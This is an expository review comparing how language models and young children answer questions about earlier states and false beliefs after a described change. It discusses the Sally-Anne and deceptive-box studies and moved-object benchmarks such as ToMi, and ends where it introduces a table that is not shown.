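# Language models answering questions about earlier world states after a described change

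## What a question about an earlier state asks, and what a wrong answer shows

When a passage describes a change, such as someone moving an object, a customer correcting an order, or a clerk overwriting an address, a careful reader can say how things stood before and after it. Language models can answer correctly about the later state and still fail on the earlier one. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, gave six models dialogues in which a speaker changes their mind. The models picked the right answer on 63.9% of questions about the new belief and 27.7% of questions about the old one.

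Young children tend to make a similar mistake in false-belief tests, which psychologists use to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. In the best-known test, the Sally-Anne story, an object is moved while its owner is away, and young children tend to expect the owner to look for it where it is now. A model that gives the present location when asked about the past one seems to be doing the same thing. It is hard to establish whether the two failures really are the same, partly because in some experiments the present location is the only possible wrong answer.

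### One story, six questions

At nine o'clock Nadia puts a key in a drawer. At noon Omar moves the key to a coat while Nadia watches. Nadia then leaves the house. At three Omar moves the key to a bowl.

The key has passed through three states: s0 (drawer), s1 (coat) and s2 (bowl). Each of Omar's moves is an update, a sentence or entry in the text that replaces one value with another. The value here is a location, but it could also be a belief or a field in a record. A past-state question asks for the value before a stated update or at a stated earlier time, and it comes in four common forms. A current-state question asks for the value after all the updates. A false-belief question asks what a character who missed an update thinks, says or will do.

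| Question | Wording | State | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past state, initial | Where was the key at the start? | s0 | drawer |
| Past state, immediately previous | Where was the key just before it was in the bowl? | s1 | coat |
| Past state, before a named event | Where was the key just before Nadia left? | s1 | coat |
| Past state, at a stated time | Where was the key at ten o'clock? | s0 | drawer |
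| Current state | Where is the key now? | s2 | bowl |
| False belief | Where will Nadia look for the key? | s1 | coat |

Questions about past states require different steps. For the initial state, a reader only has to find the first place the story gives for the key. For the immediately previous state, the reader has to find the current one and go back one step. A named event may have nothing to do with the key, so the reader has to place Nadia's departure on the same timeline as Omar's moves. The story doesn't mention ten o'clock, so the reader has to infer that the key stayed in the drawer from nine until noon. Nguyen and colleagues use two of these forms, asking what a speaker believed before the update at a given turn of the dialogue, and what the speaker believed at a given turn. The word "just" in "just before Nadia left" also matters. The key was in the drawer at some point before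 she left, so without "just", "drawer" is a defensible answer that an experimenter might mark wrong.

In stories like this one, the answer to the false-belief question is always an earlier state, the last one the character saw, even though the question seems to be about the character's mind. So "Where was the key just before Nadia left?" and "Where will Nadia look for the key?" are about the same text and have the same right answer and the same tempting wrong answer, the bowl. The false-belief question also requires inferring what Nadia saw and what she missed.

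### Naming the error and explaining it

Answering "bowl" to a past-state question or to the false-belief question is a latest-state error, because it gives the value that holds after all the updates. Answering "drawer" or "coat" when asked where the key is now is the opposite mistake, a stale-value error. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) study this second error as "stale binding" in *When Context Changes*. The terms "latest-state error" and "stale-value error" describe only the answer given.

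Other terms in this literature refer to proposed causes of wrong answers. Reality bias is the tendency of answers to shift toward what is now true when the question is about something that differs from it, such as a belief, a picture, a record or a past time. The curse of knowledge is a narrower term for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what someone else knew, or what one knew oneself earlier. Recency is a preference for whatever the text mentioned last, whether or not it is currently true. Memory researchers also speak of interference, which is retroactive when later values make an earlier one harder to recall and proactive when earlier values make the latest one harder to recall.

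Birch and Bloom (2007) tested the curse of knowledge in a well-known experiment. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges them all, so that a red one now stands where the blue one had been. Participants then estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. People who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container an average probability of 34%, while people who knew only that it had gone to "another container" gave it 23%. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven more times and estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original estimate of 0.469. Adults do seem to have the bias, but it is small. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the task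 to three OpenAI models. GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge, assigning nearly 100% to the blue container in every condition, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reasoned less well about Vicki's belief.

### Last mentioned or currently true

In the key story as told above, the bowl is both the last place mentioned and the key's current location. Recency and reality bias therefore both predict the answer "bowl", and collecting more answers to the same story can't show which one caused a wrong answer.

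Varying the order of telling can separate the right answer from those produced by recency and reality bias. *NAREOR* (2021), a paper on rewriting stories in a new order, distinguishes story order, in which events happened, from narrative order, in which the text presents them. The key's history could also be told as "The key is in the bowl. Just before that it was in the coat, and at the very start it was in the drawer." If the question is where the key was just before it was in the bowl, the right answer is "coat". Recency, or choosing the last place mentioned, gives "drawer", while reality bias, or choosing the current place, gives "bowl".

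The same method works with only two values. Suppose the current value comes last in half the stories and first in the other half, and every question asks for the past value. A model that repeats the last value mentioned fails whenever the current value comes last and succeeds whenever it comes first, so it scores 50% overall, with a gap of 100 points between the two orders. A model that always gives the current value scores zero in both orders. A researcher can therefore learn rather little from the average alone.

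*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) applies this check to belief. In one task, two characters each paint an object a different colour, an observer sees only one of them do it, and the model has to name the colour the observer thinks the object is. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, reached 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the two orders of painting. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order.

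Recency can also produce stale-value errors. Guo and colleagues kept the messages of a dialogue identical but moved one mention of an old preference, explicitly marked as historical, closer to the question. Old-value answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. Reality bias cannot explain the rise, because the old preference was no longer true.

Ordinary narratives rarely allow such a clean separation. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked five models to work out the time relations between all the events in each of 360 narratives. In 23.9% of the pairs where one event precedes the other, the text mentions the later event first. Each prompt also listed the events, in an order that matched the narration for 93.3% of pairs. The models did worst on flashbacks, which could reflect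 a preference for the order of narration or for the order of the list, and it is hard to tell which because the two orders are so similar.

### How often chance alone names the latest value

Suppose a story gives an object k distinct values and the question asks for any of them except the latest. One value is right, which leaves k − 1 wrong ones, and the latest value is one of those. If errors fall evenly on the wrong values, then

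P(latest value | wrong answer) = 1/(k − 1).

With two locations, this probability is 1. Every error names the latest location, whether it comes from bias, misreading or a random guess, so the errors provide no evidence about bias. The baseline is 50% with the three locations of the key story and 25% with five. Among 40 errors on five-location stories, about 10 should name the latest location by chance. If the errors are independent, 16 would be a little over two standard deviations above that. These baselines require the locations to be distinct. If Omar puts the key back in the drawer, the latest location is also the initial one, so naming it is a correct answer to the initial-state question.

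Guo and colleagues make the equivalent calculation for stale-value errors, measuring how often a wrong answer names the most recent of the old values. With four old values, the share would be 25% if the errors were spread evenly, but Qwen2.5-7B returned the most recent one in 92 of 113 such errors, or 81.4%. With eight old values, the share was 43.9%, compared with 12.5% for an even spread. The errors cluster near the end of the sequence far more than chance would predict.

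The two-location problem affects some of the best-known work on the subject, including *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-3 on ToMi, a set of machine-generated stories about moved objects. The paper describes the model as "defaulting to the most recent object location". Every ToMi question has two possible answers, the original location and the final one, so the content of the wrong answers could not have shown this. The evidence came from the accuracy scores. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did best on questions about characters who had seen the move, for whom the most recent location is the right answer.

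In a two-value design, guessing gets half the questions right, so accuracy below 50% can reveal a bias. Steele and colleagues report that a 3B model scored 28% on two-colour items about what one character thinks another believes, which they attribute to a default bias toward reality. The same model scored 94% when the item contained only one colour, so that copying it was enough.

The even spread is an assumption, and often a poor one. In one sample question from Nguyen and colleagues, a customer first believes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The other two options, online booking only and no reservations needed, are distractors. An even spread would put a third of the errors on the latest belief. But a model that mildly favored options mentioned in the dialogue would avoid the distractors and choose the latest belief nearly every time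 it erred, even without a bias toward recent information. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores on old beliefs to recency, and they may well be right, but the average of 27.7% is no evidence for this because it is close to the 25% expected from guessing. LLaMA 3.1-8B's 12.1% is better evidence, because a score so far below 25% means that something biased the model toward wrong options, although we can't tell from the score which ones.

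The violin experiment shows why an uninformed group is a better baseline than an even spread. The people who did not know where the violin had gone gave the blue container 71%, which left 29% for the other three, or just under 10% each if spread evenly. But they gave red 23%, presumably because it stood where the blue one had been. The informed group gave red 34%, which would look like an effect of 24 points against an even spread but is only 11 points above the uninformed group. A model could be given the same control, using a version of the story that lists all the containers and has Omar move the key to "another" one.

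Scoring matters as much as the baseline. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions about changed preferences in two formats, and accuracy was nearly identical, at 69.3% with free answers and 70.9% with multiple choice. Yet old preferences made up 82.1% of the errors in free answers, by a count that relied partly on GPT-4o as a judge, and only 29.4% in multiple choice. They also checked two existing benchmarks, counting an error as an old-state error only if it exactly matched an earlier state of the object in question. This was true of 1.4% of errors in BABILong, a benchmark of facts scattered through long texts, and 25.9% in Entity Tracking, which follows the contents of boxes, so most errors in both benchmarks matched no earlier state.

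### Four tests of a match

Suppose a model makes latest-state errors on both past-state and false-belief questions. Four tests, ordered from weakest to strongest, can help show whether the errors match.

1. **Direction.** Wrong answers to both kinds of question name the latest value more often than chance.
2. **Co-occurrence.** The same models, and the same stories, fail both.
3. **Manipulation.** Changes to the text that raise one error also raise the other.
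4. **Intervention.** Altering the internal process behind one answer changes the other.

Passing the direction test shows little. A reader might miss the past-state question by overlooking the word "before", and miss the false-belief question by losing track of who was in the room. In both cases the reader falls back on the most available answer, which is the bowl. Teaching this reader to keep track of who saw what will remove the false-belief errors but not the past-state errors.

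The same error can have more than one explanation. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* discusses a 2016 experiment by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon in which two-and-a-half-year-olds who knew where an apple now was pointed there more often than chance. The experimenters thought the children could not yet hold back the impulse to point at the apple's real location, but a curse of knowledge would produce the same pointing.

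*The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions* (Samuel, Legg and colleagues, 2018) compared memory and belief directly in adults. Tom buries a key in a garden and goes indoors, and Rachel moves it. After a word puzzle, participants click on an empty strip to show where they remember Tom burying the key, or where Tom believes it is. They can click anywhere on the strip, which avoids the two-location problem. In the group that answered both questions, the median click was shifted toward the new location by 1.7% of the strip's length for memory and 2.4% for belief, with no reliable difference between them. This result passes the direction test. But when Rachel moved the object farther, the shift disappeared for both questions, and Samuel and colleagues concluded that the task may be too insensitive to detect effects of reasoning about minds. The similar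 shifts are therefore weak evidence that the memory and belief errors have a common cause. *False-belief reasoning from 3 to 92 years of age* uses the same task and controls for memory when measuring egocentric bias. That control makes sense only if forgetting and bias can be told apart, which is disputed for language models.

Errors that occur together on the same stories are better evidence of a link. If a model misses the past-state question on 20% of stories and the false-belief question on 30%, and the failures are unrelated, it should miss both on about 6%. A much higher figure suggests a link, but it may also arise because some stories are hard and some models are weak. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the two smallest models scored lowest on every type of question, including those about old beliefs and false beliefs. A fair test needs another question about the same story that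 is equally hard but whose wrong answers do not tend to be the latest value.

In the manipulation test, an experimenter adds moves after Nadia leaves, pads the story with filler, mentions the bowl again near the question, or tells the events in reverse order. If errors on the false-belief and past-state questions have a common cause, they should increase together. Added length is the least convincing of these changes, because a longer text makes most questions harder. A change aimed at a single step is more informative. Stating less plainly what Nadia saw should increase errors on the false-belief question but not on the past-state questions. If errors increased on both, the case for a shared process would be stronger.

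Intervention requires access to the model's internals, and it matters because a wrong answer does not show that the model has lost the right one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On dialogues where Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value a mean probability of 84.8%. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports that after a dialogue changes a detail, the old value can still be read at its original mention with 87% to 90% accuracy across models, and the new value at its own mention with 89% to 94%. Since both values are still present, the error may come from selecting between them.

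In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) test whether a model makes that selection in the same way for different contexts. They find a small part of the model's activity that controls the answer for one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and then apply the same intervention to sentences about the past or about someone's belief. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random intervention and 1 is full control, the transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models of about 3 billion parameters. This is the strongest sort of evidence available, but the test used only short sentences about the colours of everyday things. Even if a model selects values by the same process in each context, its errors may still differ between contexts in a long story with many moves.

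## Children asked what was there before

Since the 1980s psychologists have asked children past-state and false-belief questions about the same events. They usually used the past-state question to check memory, because a child who says Sally will look for her marble where it is now may just have forgotten where she left it. When the same child answers both questions about one story, we can also see whether children who wrongly give the latest state when asked about a belief do the same when asked about the past.

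### Where the marble was in the beginning

Wimmer and Perner (1983) devised the moved-object story in *Beliefs about beliefs* and tried it on children aged three to nine. Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to a green cupboard, and the child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. Children under four usually choose the green cupboard, where the chocolate now is.

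Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used a version with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. Each child then answered a false-belief question ("Where will Sally look for her marble?"), a current-state question ("Where is the marble really?") and a past-state, or memory, question ("Where was the marble in the beginning?"). The right answer to both the false-belief and memory questions is the basket.

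The children were 27 typically developing preschoolers with an average age of four years and five months, 14 children with Down's syndrome, and 20 autistic children with an average age of nearly twelve and an average verbal mental age of five years and five months. All 61 answered the memory and reality questions correctly in both trials. On the belief question, 23 of the preschoolers, 12 of the children with Down's syndrome and 4 of the autistic children were right both times. The other 16 autistic children knew where the marble had been but still expected Sally to look where it was now.

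In the second trial the marble went into the experimenter's pocket, so the children had three places to choose from. All 16 children who failed pointed to the pocket, whereas about eight would have done so if they had chosen evenly between the two wrong places. This shows that their wrong answers favored the marble's present location.

The memory question is rather easy, though. The words "in the beginning" specify which time the question is about, and the first place in the story is always the right answer, whereas "Where will Sally look?" doesn't indicate that an earlier state matters. Baron-Cohen and colleagues saw no reason to think that their questions differed in linguistic complexity. That may be true of the grammar, but the child still has to do more to work out which moment is relevant to the question about Sally. And because every child answered the memory question correctly, we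 can't tell from the scores whether children were also tempted, though less strongly, to answer it with the present location.

### Remembering one's own mistake

A false-belief question can also be about the past. In the deceptive-box task, a child sees a familiar container, such as a tube of Smarties (a brand of sweets), and says what they think is in it. The experimenter opens the tube, shows that it holds a pencil, closes it again and asks, "What did you think was inside?" Many three-year-olds answer "a pencil". These children fail to report a change in their own belief, which psychologists call representational change.

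Gopnik and Astington (1988) tested whether these children simply had trouble with questions about earlier times. In a control task, they showed children a toy house, swapped its contents and asked what had been inside before. Even three-year-olds found this easy, according to Saltmarsh's (1995) doctoral thesis, *Realism and Representation in Children's Early Conception of Mind*. The children could evidently understand a question in the past tense and set aside what was in the house now.

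Yet some questions about past events do produce the error. In one of Saltmarsh's experiments, 34 children had to report what they had told her was in the deceptive box, and another 37 had to report what they had thought was in it. Only 21% of the first group and 30% of the second answered correctly, which was not a significant difference. What a child said a minute ago is a past fact, like where a marble was, and recalling it needs no theory of mind. The children's trouble therefore can't be limited to questions with the word "think" in them, since they also fail to report their own words when those words were wrong.

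Playing the children a video of themselves naming the expected contents raised their scores to 62% for what they had said and 70% for what they had thought. A child who just repeated the last thing heard on the video would do well on both questions. Saltmarsh tested for this in further experiments and concluded that the children were making real judgements about their beliefs.

### When the contents really change

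The deceptive-box question, unlike the toy-house question, is about a belief, and that belief was false. Wimmer and Hartl (1991), in *Against the Cartesian view of mind*, separated these two differences with what they called a state-change task. The child says that a Smarties tube holds Smarties, and the experimenter opens it to show that it does. She then replaces the Smarties with a pencil, closes the tube and asks what the child had thought was inside. The question is the same as in the deceptive-box task, but the earlier belief was true.

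Among three- and four-year-olds, 86% answered the state-change question correctly, compared with 38% on the deceptive box. If the children had misheard "What did you think was inside?" as "What do you think is inside?", they would have failed both tasks. To test whether embarrassment explained the errors, Wimmer and Hartl also asked children what Kasperl, a puppet from German television who is famous for getting things wrong, had believed. Three-year-olds credited him with knowing the real contents as often as they credited themselves.

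Their own explanation was that young children have no concept of belief and so interpret "What did you think was inside?" as "What was inside?" In the state-change task this reading happens to give the right answer, because the children's earlier belief was true. On this account, the children can answer questions about a past state but not yet about a false belief.

In *Realism and children's early grasp of mental representation*, Saltmarsh, Mitchell and Robinson (1995) argued that many of these children were reporting beliefs after all. They proposed that present reality attracts young children's attention so strongly that it masks their understanding of belief. Seeing the expected Smarties gives the belief a physical counterpart, which makes it easier to recall once the pencil has replaced them. This fits an earlier experiment by Mitchell and Lacohée (1991), in which children who posted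 a picture of what they thought was in the box were better at reporting that belief later.

The crucial test made the belief false while keeping the real change of contents. A Daffy Duck puppet "whispers" that a cornflakes box holds cornflakes, then goes to sleep in a case. The experimenter shows the child the cornflakes inside, swaps them for a wooden elephant and wakes the puppet. She asks, "What does Daffy think is inside the box now?" A child who overlooks the word "think" will hear a question about the present contents and say "elephant". Of 42 children aged three to four, 48% gave the puppet's belief correctly, compared with 24% when the box had held the unexpected object all along.

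This is evidence against Wimmer and Hartl's account, but 48% is also about what children would score by guessing between the two things they had seen in the box. Another of Saltmarsh's experiments makes guessing a less likely explanation. A deceptive box held two different contents in succession, and most children asked about the earlier belief named the current contents rather than the previous ones. Children who were guessing would have named each about equally often, and children who took the question to mean "What was inside?" would have named the previous contents. Earlier contents seem to help children answer correctly only when those contents match the belief.

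The children had also kept track of the swap. In a separate group of 22, all but one could say what was in the box after the change, but only three could say what the puppet believed in a deceptive-box trial.

The original moved-object story is an awkward case for the masking account. Children see the chocolate in the blue cupboard before it is moved, yet young children still say Maxi will look in the green one. Having seen the believed state can therefore help only partly, which is consistent with a score of 48%.

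### Outdated photographs

If children's answers are generally biased toward present reality, the bias should also appear with representations that don't involve a mind, such as photographs. Zaitchik (1990), in *When representations conflict with reality*, tested this with an instant camera. Someone photographs an object in one place, the object is moved to another, and the child, who can't see the print, says where the object is in the picture. Preschoolers found this no easier than a false-belief task. When they were wrong, they named the object's current location, as they do in the moved-object story.

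Leekam and Perner (1991), in *Does the autistic child have a "metarepresentational" deficit?*, found a different pattern in autistic children, who passed Zaitchik's photograph task but failed on false belief. Leslie and Thaiss (1992), in *Domain specificity in conceptual development*, also found that autistic children scored at or near the maximum on pictures and very poorly on belief. If one general bias toward the present state caused both errors, the children who failed on belief should have failed on photographs too.

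Saltmarsh's results are particularly useful because she gave all of these tasks to the same children. The typically developing children were about three and a half to four and a half years old. The autistic children were 7 to 17 and had verbal mental ages of at least four.

| Task | What the child had to report | 41 typically developing children | 24 autistic children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory control | What was in the box before the swap | 100% | 100% |
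| State change | What the child had thought, when the belief was true | 80% | 63% |
| Deceptive box | What the child had thought, when the belief was false | 39% | 29% |
| Photograph | What an outdated photograph showed | 49% | 83% |
| Drawing | What an outdated drawing showed | 59% | 71% |

The autistic children were much older, so they may have done better on photographs because they knew more about cameras, as Perner suggested. That can't easily explain why the same children did much worse on the deceptive box, or why they also did fairly well on drawings. *Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* (1995) provides some further support, since its autistic participants matched others with learning disabilities on tasks with models and photographs but did worse on false belief. However, the model and photograph tasks tested whether participants could use a picture or model as a symbol, and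 did not involve an outdated picture.

A more basic objection is that an outdated photograph isn't false. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, dispute the assumption that the photograph and false-belief tasks differ only in whether a mind is involved. A photograph of a teddy bear in a hat still accurately shows the bear as it was when the photograph was taken, even if the bear now wears a scarf. Maxi's belief, however, is about where the chocolate is now, and it is wrong.

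If this is right, the photograph task asks about the past through a picture, and autistic children's success on it is consistent with their perfect scores on the memory control. Typically developing children, however, fell from 100% on the memory control to 49% on the photograph. One likely reason is that the question, "In the picture, what is Teddy wearing?", is in the present tense, and a child who thinks it is about the bear on the table will answer "a scarf". Drawing children's attention to the back of the photograph improves their answers, but drawing their attention to the person with the false belief doesn't help them answer questions about belief. This suggests that children fail the two tasks for different reasons, even though preschoolers find them about equally hard.

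Comparing which children passed which tasks leads to the same conclusion. Among Saltmarsh's typically developing children, success on the photograph did not predict success on the deceptive box. Success on the deceptive box was related to success on the state change, and every child who passed the first also passed the second. In the autistic group, those two tasks were unrelated, and success on the state change was related to success on the photograph. Saltmarsh suggests that the typically developing children answered the state-change question by recalling a belief, and the autistic children by recalling what had been in the box. This is only a hint, because the groups were small and the autistic children's results on the deceptive box were also related to those on the drawing, which she had not expected. The results do show that two groups can give the same right answer to a question about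 the past by different means.

### If nobody had moved it

Psychologists call "Where would the chocolate be if Maxi's mother had not moved it?" a counterfactual question. It has the same right answer as "Where was the chocolate at the start?" Like a question about Maxi's belief, it asks the child to reason from something that isn't true, but it doesn't mention anyone's belief.

Riggs, Peterson and colleagues (1998), in *Are errors in false belief tasks symptomatic of a broader difficulty*, asked preschoolers false-belief questions and counterfactual questions about physical states. Children who wrongly gave the present state as the answer to one kind of question tended to do the same for the other, and the correlation held after controlling for age and vocabulary. In a further experiment, the children made fewer of these errors about a hypothetical future, so imagining something other than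 the present was not the whole difficulty. Unlike a hypothetical future, a counterfactual requires the child to deny something that has happened.

These results suggest that false-belief errors are part of a broader difficulty, but that difficulty doesn't obviously extend to questions about the past. A child can answer "Where was it?" by recalling an earlier location. To answer "Where would it be?", the child has to imagine that the move didn't happen and work out what follows, though the answer may be the same location. Riggs and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, and a correlation can't show that one ability depends on the other. Counterfactual questions also tend to be easier than false-belief questions, so answering false-belief questions must require something more.

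We can't make the same comparison with the memory question at this age. Nearly every child gets it right, so there are hardly any errors to correlate with anything else.

### Adults and uncertain beliefs

Adults pass the Sally-Anne test, so researchers need a more sensitive measure to find any bias in them. The violin experiment described earlier, from *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), used probability estimates for this reason. Birch and Bloom also found that the bias depended on plausibility. Knowing where the violin really was affected people's estimates when Vicki had some reason to look there, as she did with the red container. If knowledge of the real location displaced the belief, an implausible container should have had the same effect. The effect was also smaller in Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's replications, so it is risky to base much of an explanation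 on it.

Adults make a similar error, called hindsight bias. After learning how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely they had thought it beforehand. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning* (2021) compares this with false-belief errors. In both cases people fail to ignore what they now know, but hindsight bias concerns uncertain judgements, whereas a child who hears about Maxi knows for certain where he put the chocolate. When a false-belief task is made uncertain, older children make errors too.

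Samuel and colleagues found similar shifts for memory and belief when adults marked where a key was buried. This may be because an exact position is less certain than an answer like "the basket". Past-state and false-belief answers may follow the same pattern when a person has to estimate both, and differ when one of them is a fact that the person remembers.

### What a matched test needs

The most often cited comparison is between the memory and belief questions in the Sally-Anne test, which differ in tense, in the cue to the relevant time, in whether they mention a person and in whether the child must work out what that person missed. Saltmarsh's memory control is closer to a fair match. The control question was "When you first saw the box, before we opened it, what was inside?", and the state-change question only added "did you think". The events and the right answer were the same for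 both questions.

Of the 41 typically developing children, 8 passed the memory control but failed the state-change task, as did 9 of the 24 autistic children. This would not be expected if young children simply ignored the reference to thinking. Asking about a belief made the question harder even when the belief had been true. The typically developing children's scores dropped more when the belief was false, from 80% to 39%. Part of that second drop may have occurred because the expected contents had never been in the box, since scores on the puppet's false belief doubled when the child had seen them there.

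The same steps are possible with the story of Nadia's key, which was in a coat when she left and is now in a bowl. "What was the key in when Nadia left?" asks about a past fact. "What did Nadia think the key was in when she left?" asks about a belief that was true at the time. "What does Nadia think the key is in now?" asks about a belief that is now false. The right answer to all three is the coat, and the latest-state error is always the bowl. A reader who often answers "bowl" to all three has trouble with earlier states in general, while one who does so only on the last question has trouble with false belief. A perfect score on "Where was the key at the start?" would not distinguish between these readers.

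## Memory questions beside belief questions in stories about moved objects

Researchers who test language models adopted the Sally-Anne story along with its memory and reality questions. Between 2018 and 2023, models usually answered the memory question correctly and often got the belief question wrong. This suggests that past-state errors and false-belief errors are different failures, but the memory question in these datasets is easier than it looks.

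### Four questions about the milk

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, built a dataset from three kinds of story in which Anne moves milk from a fridge to a pantry. In the first, Sally stays in the kitchen. In the second, she leaves before the move. In the third, she also leaves before the move, but comes back after Anne has left. Nematzadeh and colleagues treat all containers as transparent, so Sally now knows that the milk is in the pantry. Anne doesn't know that Sally has returned.

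Besides the memory and reality questions, each story has a first-order question ("Where will Sally look for the milk?") and a second-order question about what one character thinks another believes ("Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?").

| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves | Sally leaves and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality | pantry | pantry | pantry |
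| First-order | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order | pantry | fridge | fridge |

In every story, the right answer to the memory question is the first container. A model trained on such stories can always answer correctly by naming the first container whenever the question mentions the beginning, without tracking what happens in the story. The first-order belief question has no such shortcut, because its answer depends on whether Sally left and whether she came back.

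Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four neural networks with forms of memory or relational reasoning on 10,000 examples. One, the End-to-End Memory Network, stores each sentence separately and weighs the sentences by their similarity to the question. Its results varied a lot between training runs. Its median accuracy was close to 100% on the memory, reality and second-order questions, but around 50% on first-order questions about the two kinds of story in which Sally leaves. People, by contrast, find second-order questions harder than first-order ones.

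The network failed to tell two similar kinds of story apart, a problem that has little to do with minds. Sally leaves in both, but the answers to the first-order question differ. When Nematzadeh and colleagues changed the labels so that both had the same answer, median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The network might have done just as badly on a past-state question whose answer depended on whether Sally came back, but the dataset has no such question.

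### One ToMi story

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi, which became the standard dataset of this kind. Earlier stories followed a strict template, so a network could learn the order of the sentences instead of what happened. ToMi's generator shuffles the order of the move and the characters' exits, sometimes has a third character come and go, and inserts up to two irrelevant remarks about what someone likes or hates. It keeps generating stories until it has equal numbers of the three kinds.

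In an example story from *Textual Time Travel* (Arodi and Cheung, 2021), William and Jackson enter a bedroom, and an apple is in a red envelope. Jackson leaves, and William then moves the apple to a green basket. The story also includes details about Jackson loving a strawberry and Logan having been in and out of the living room.

| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Where was the apple at the beginning? | red envelope |
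| Reality | Where is the apple really? | green basket |
| First-order, true belief | Where will William look for the apple? | green basket |
| First-order, false belief | Where will Jackson look for the apple? | red envelope |
| Second-order | Where does William think that Jackson searches for the apple? | red envelope |
| Second-order | Where does Jackson think that William searches for the apple? | red envelope |

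ToMi's generator moves the object only once per story, so the envelope is the apple's initial location, its previous location and the place where Jackson last saw it. A model can therefore answer the questions about Jackson correctly by naming the first container, without working out what he saw. ToMi also has the two-location problem described earlier, because it uses only two containers.

### Wrong labels and missing rooms

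The original ToMi answer key was often wrong on questions like the last one in the table. Arodi and Cheung found that the generator failed to update its record of second-order beliefs when a character left before the move, or when a character who had left went into a different room. In their examples, the answer marked correct is the object's latest location, which the character couldn't have known. A model with a reality bias therefore gained points on these questions, while a model that reasoned correctly lost points.

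Arodi and Cheung corrected the generator and produced the dataset again. Sap and colleagues removed the items they found had been answered from an all-knowing perspective. This reduced the portion they used for testing from 5,994 items to 5,170, a cut of nearly 14%.

Another flaw is that the stories often omit the containers' locations. In the apple story, the reader has to infer that the red envelope is in the bedroom from the fact that William is there when he moves the apple out of it. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, showed that people don't always make this inference. In their example, Ethan goes from a front yard to a kitchen, and Oliver, who is still in the yard, moves an object out of a basket. ToMi's answer is that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. 80% of people agreed when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20%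 did when he moved an apple to a pantry, presumably because pantries tend to be in kitchens. The test had only 20 participants, but the difference is large. Sclar and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a sentence specifying the room each container is in.

This flaw makes belief questions harder without affecting memory questions. Answering that the apple started in the envelope doesn't require knowing which room the envelope is in. Missing information about rooms may therefore explain some of the gap between memory and belief scores on the uncorrected dataset.

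Even the corrected dataset is unbalanced. Arodi and Cheung count 1,571 first-order questions about true beliefs in their test set and 424 about false ones. A model that always named the latest location would score 79% on first-order questions, so a model can get a respectable overall score without tracking who saw what.

### GPT-3 on facts and beliefs

Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 519 factual questions and 1,342 belief questions from ToMi. When the prompt included worked examples, the largest version, Davinci, answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly but only 55–60% of the belief questions. A model that always named the object's latest location would have scored 58% on the belief questions, because 778 of them were about true beliefs. As Davinci's accuracy on true beliefs rose to the peak described earlier and then fell, its accuracy on false beliefs did roughly the opposite,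 which would be expected if it defaulted to the latest location.

GPT-3 seems to have been able to retrieve the old location but failed to use it when the question was about a belief. The factual score combines memory and reality questions, so strong results on reality questions could hide weaker results on memory questions. However, the factual set had 278 memory questions and 241 reality questions. At 90% overall there would be about 52 errors, and even if all of them were on memory questions, accuracy on those would still be 81%. An appendix by Sap and colleagues plots how often Davinci chose the final location. It did so almost always on reality questions and almost never on memory questions, which means that its memory score was close to perfect.

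The worked examples are a more serious problem. Sap and colleagues always used examples of the same type as the question, so the prompt for a memory question contained only other memory questions, and the answer to every one was the original location. This made memory questions easier, because GPT-3 could continue the pattern by choosing the first container and ignoring the words "at the beginning". Always choosing the same container would not work for belief questions, because half of their examples were about true beliefs and half about false ones.

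In 2023 Sap and colleagues added results for newer OpenAI models, this time without worked examples. These models improved on factual questions but not much on belief questions, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60% and GPT-4 scored 59%.

### Memory and reality scored separately

Sclar and colleagues also tested models without worked examples and reported results for memory and reality questions separately. They used a corrected version of ToMi with 100 questions of each type. Their results allow a better comparison than the raw scores because we can remove the effect of a preference for one location.

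Suppose a model names the latest location on a share *p* of first-order questions, whether or not the character saw the move. It will then score *p* on true beliefs and 100% − *p* on false beliefs, and the two scores will add up to 100%. So we can measure how well it distinguishes the two cases by adding the scores and subtracting 100:

sensitivity to what the character saw = true-belief score + false-belief score − 100.

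A model that ignores what the character saw scores 0 on this measure, whichever location it prefers, and a perfect model scores 100. The same calculation with the memory and reality scores measures whether a model distinguishes past from present. The table shows both measures for six of the nine models that Sclar and colleagues tested.

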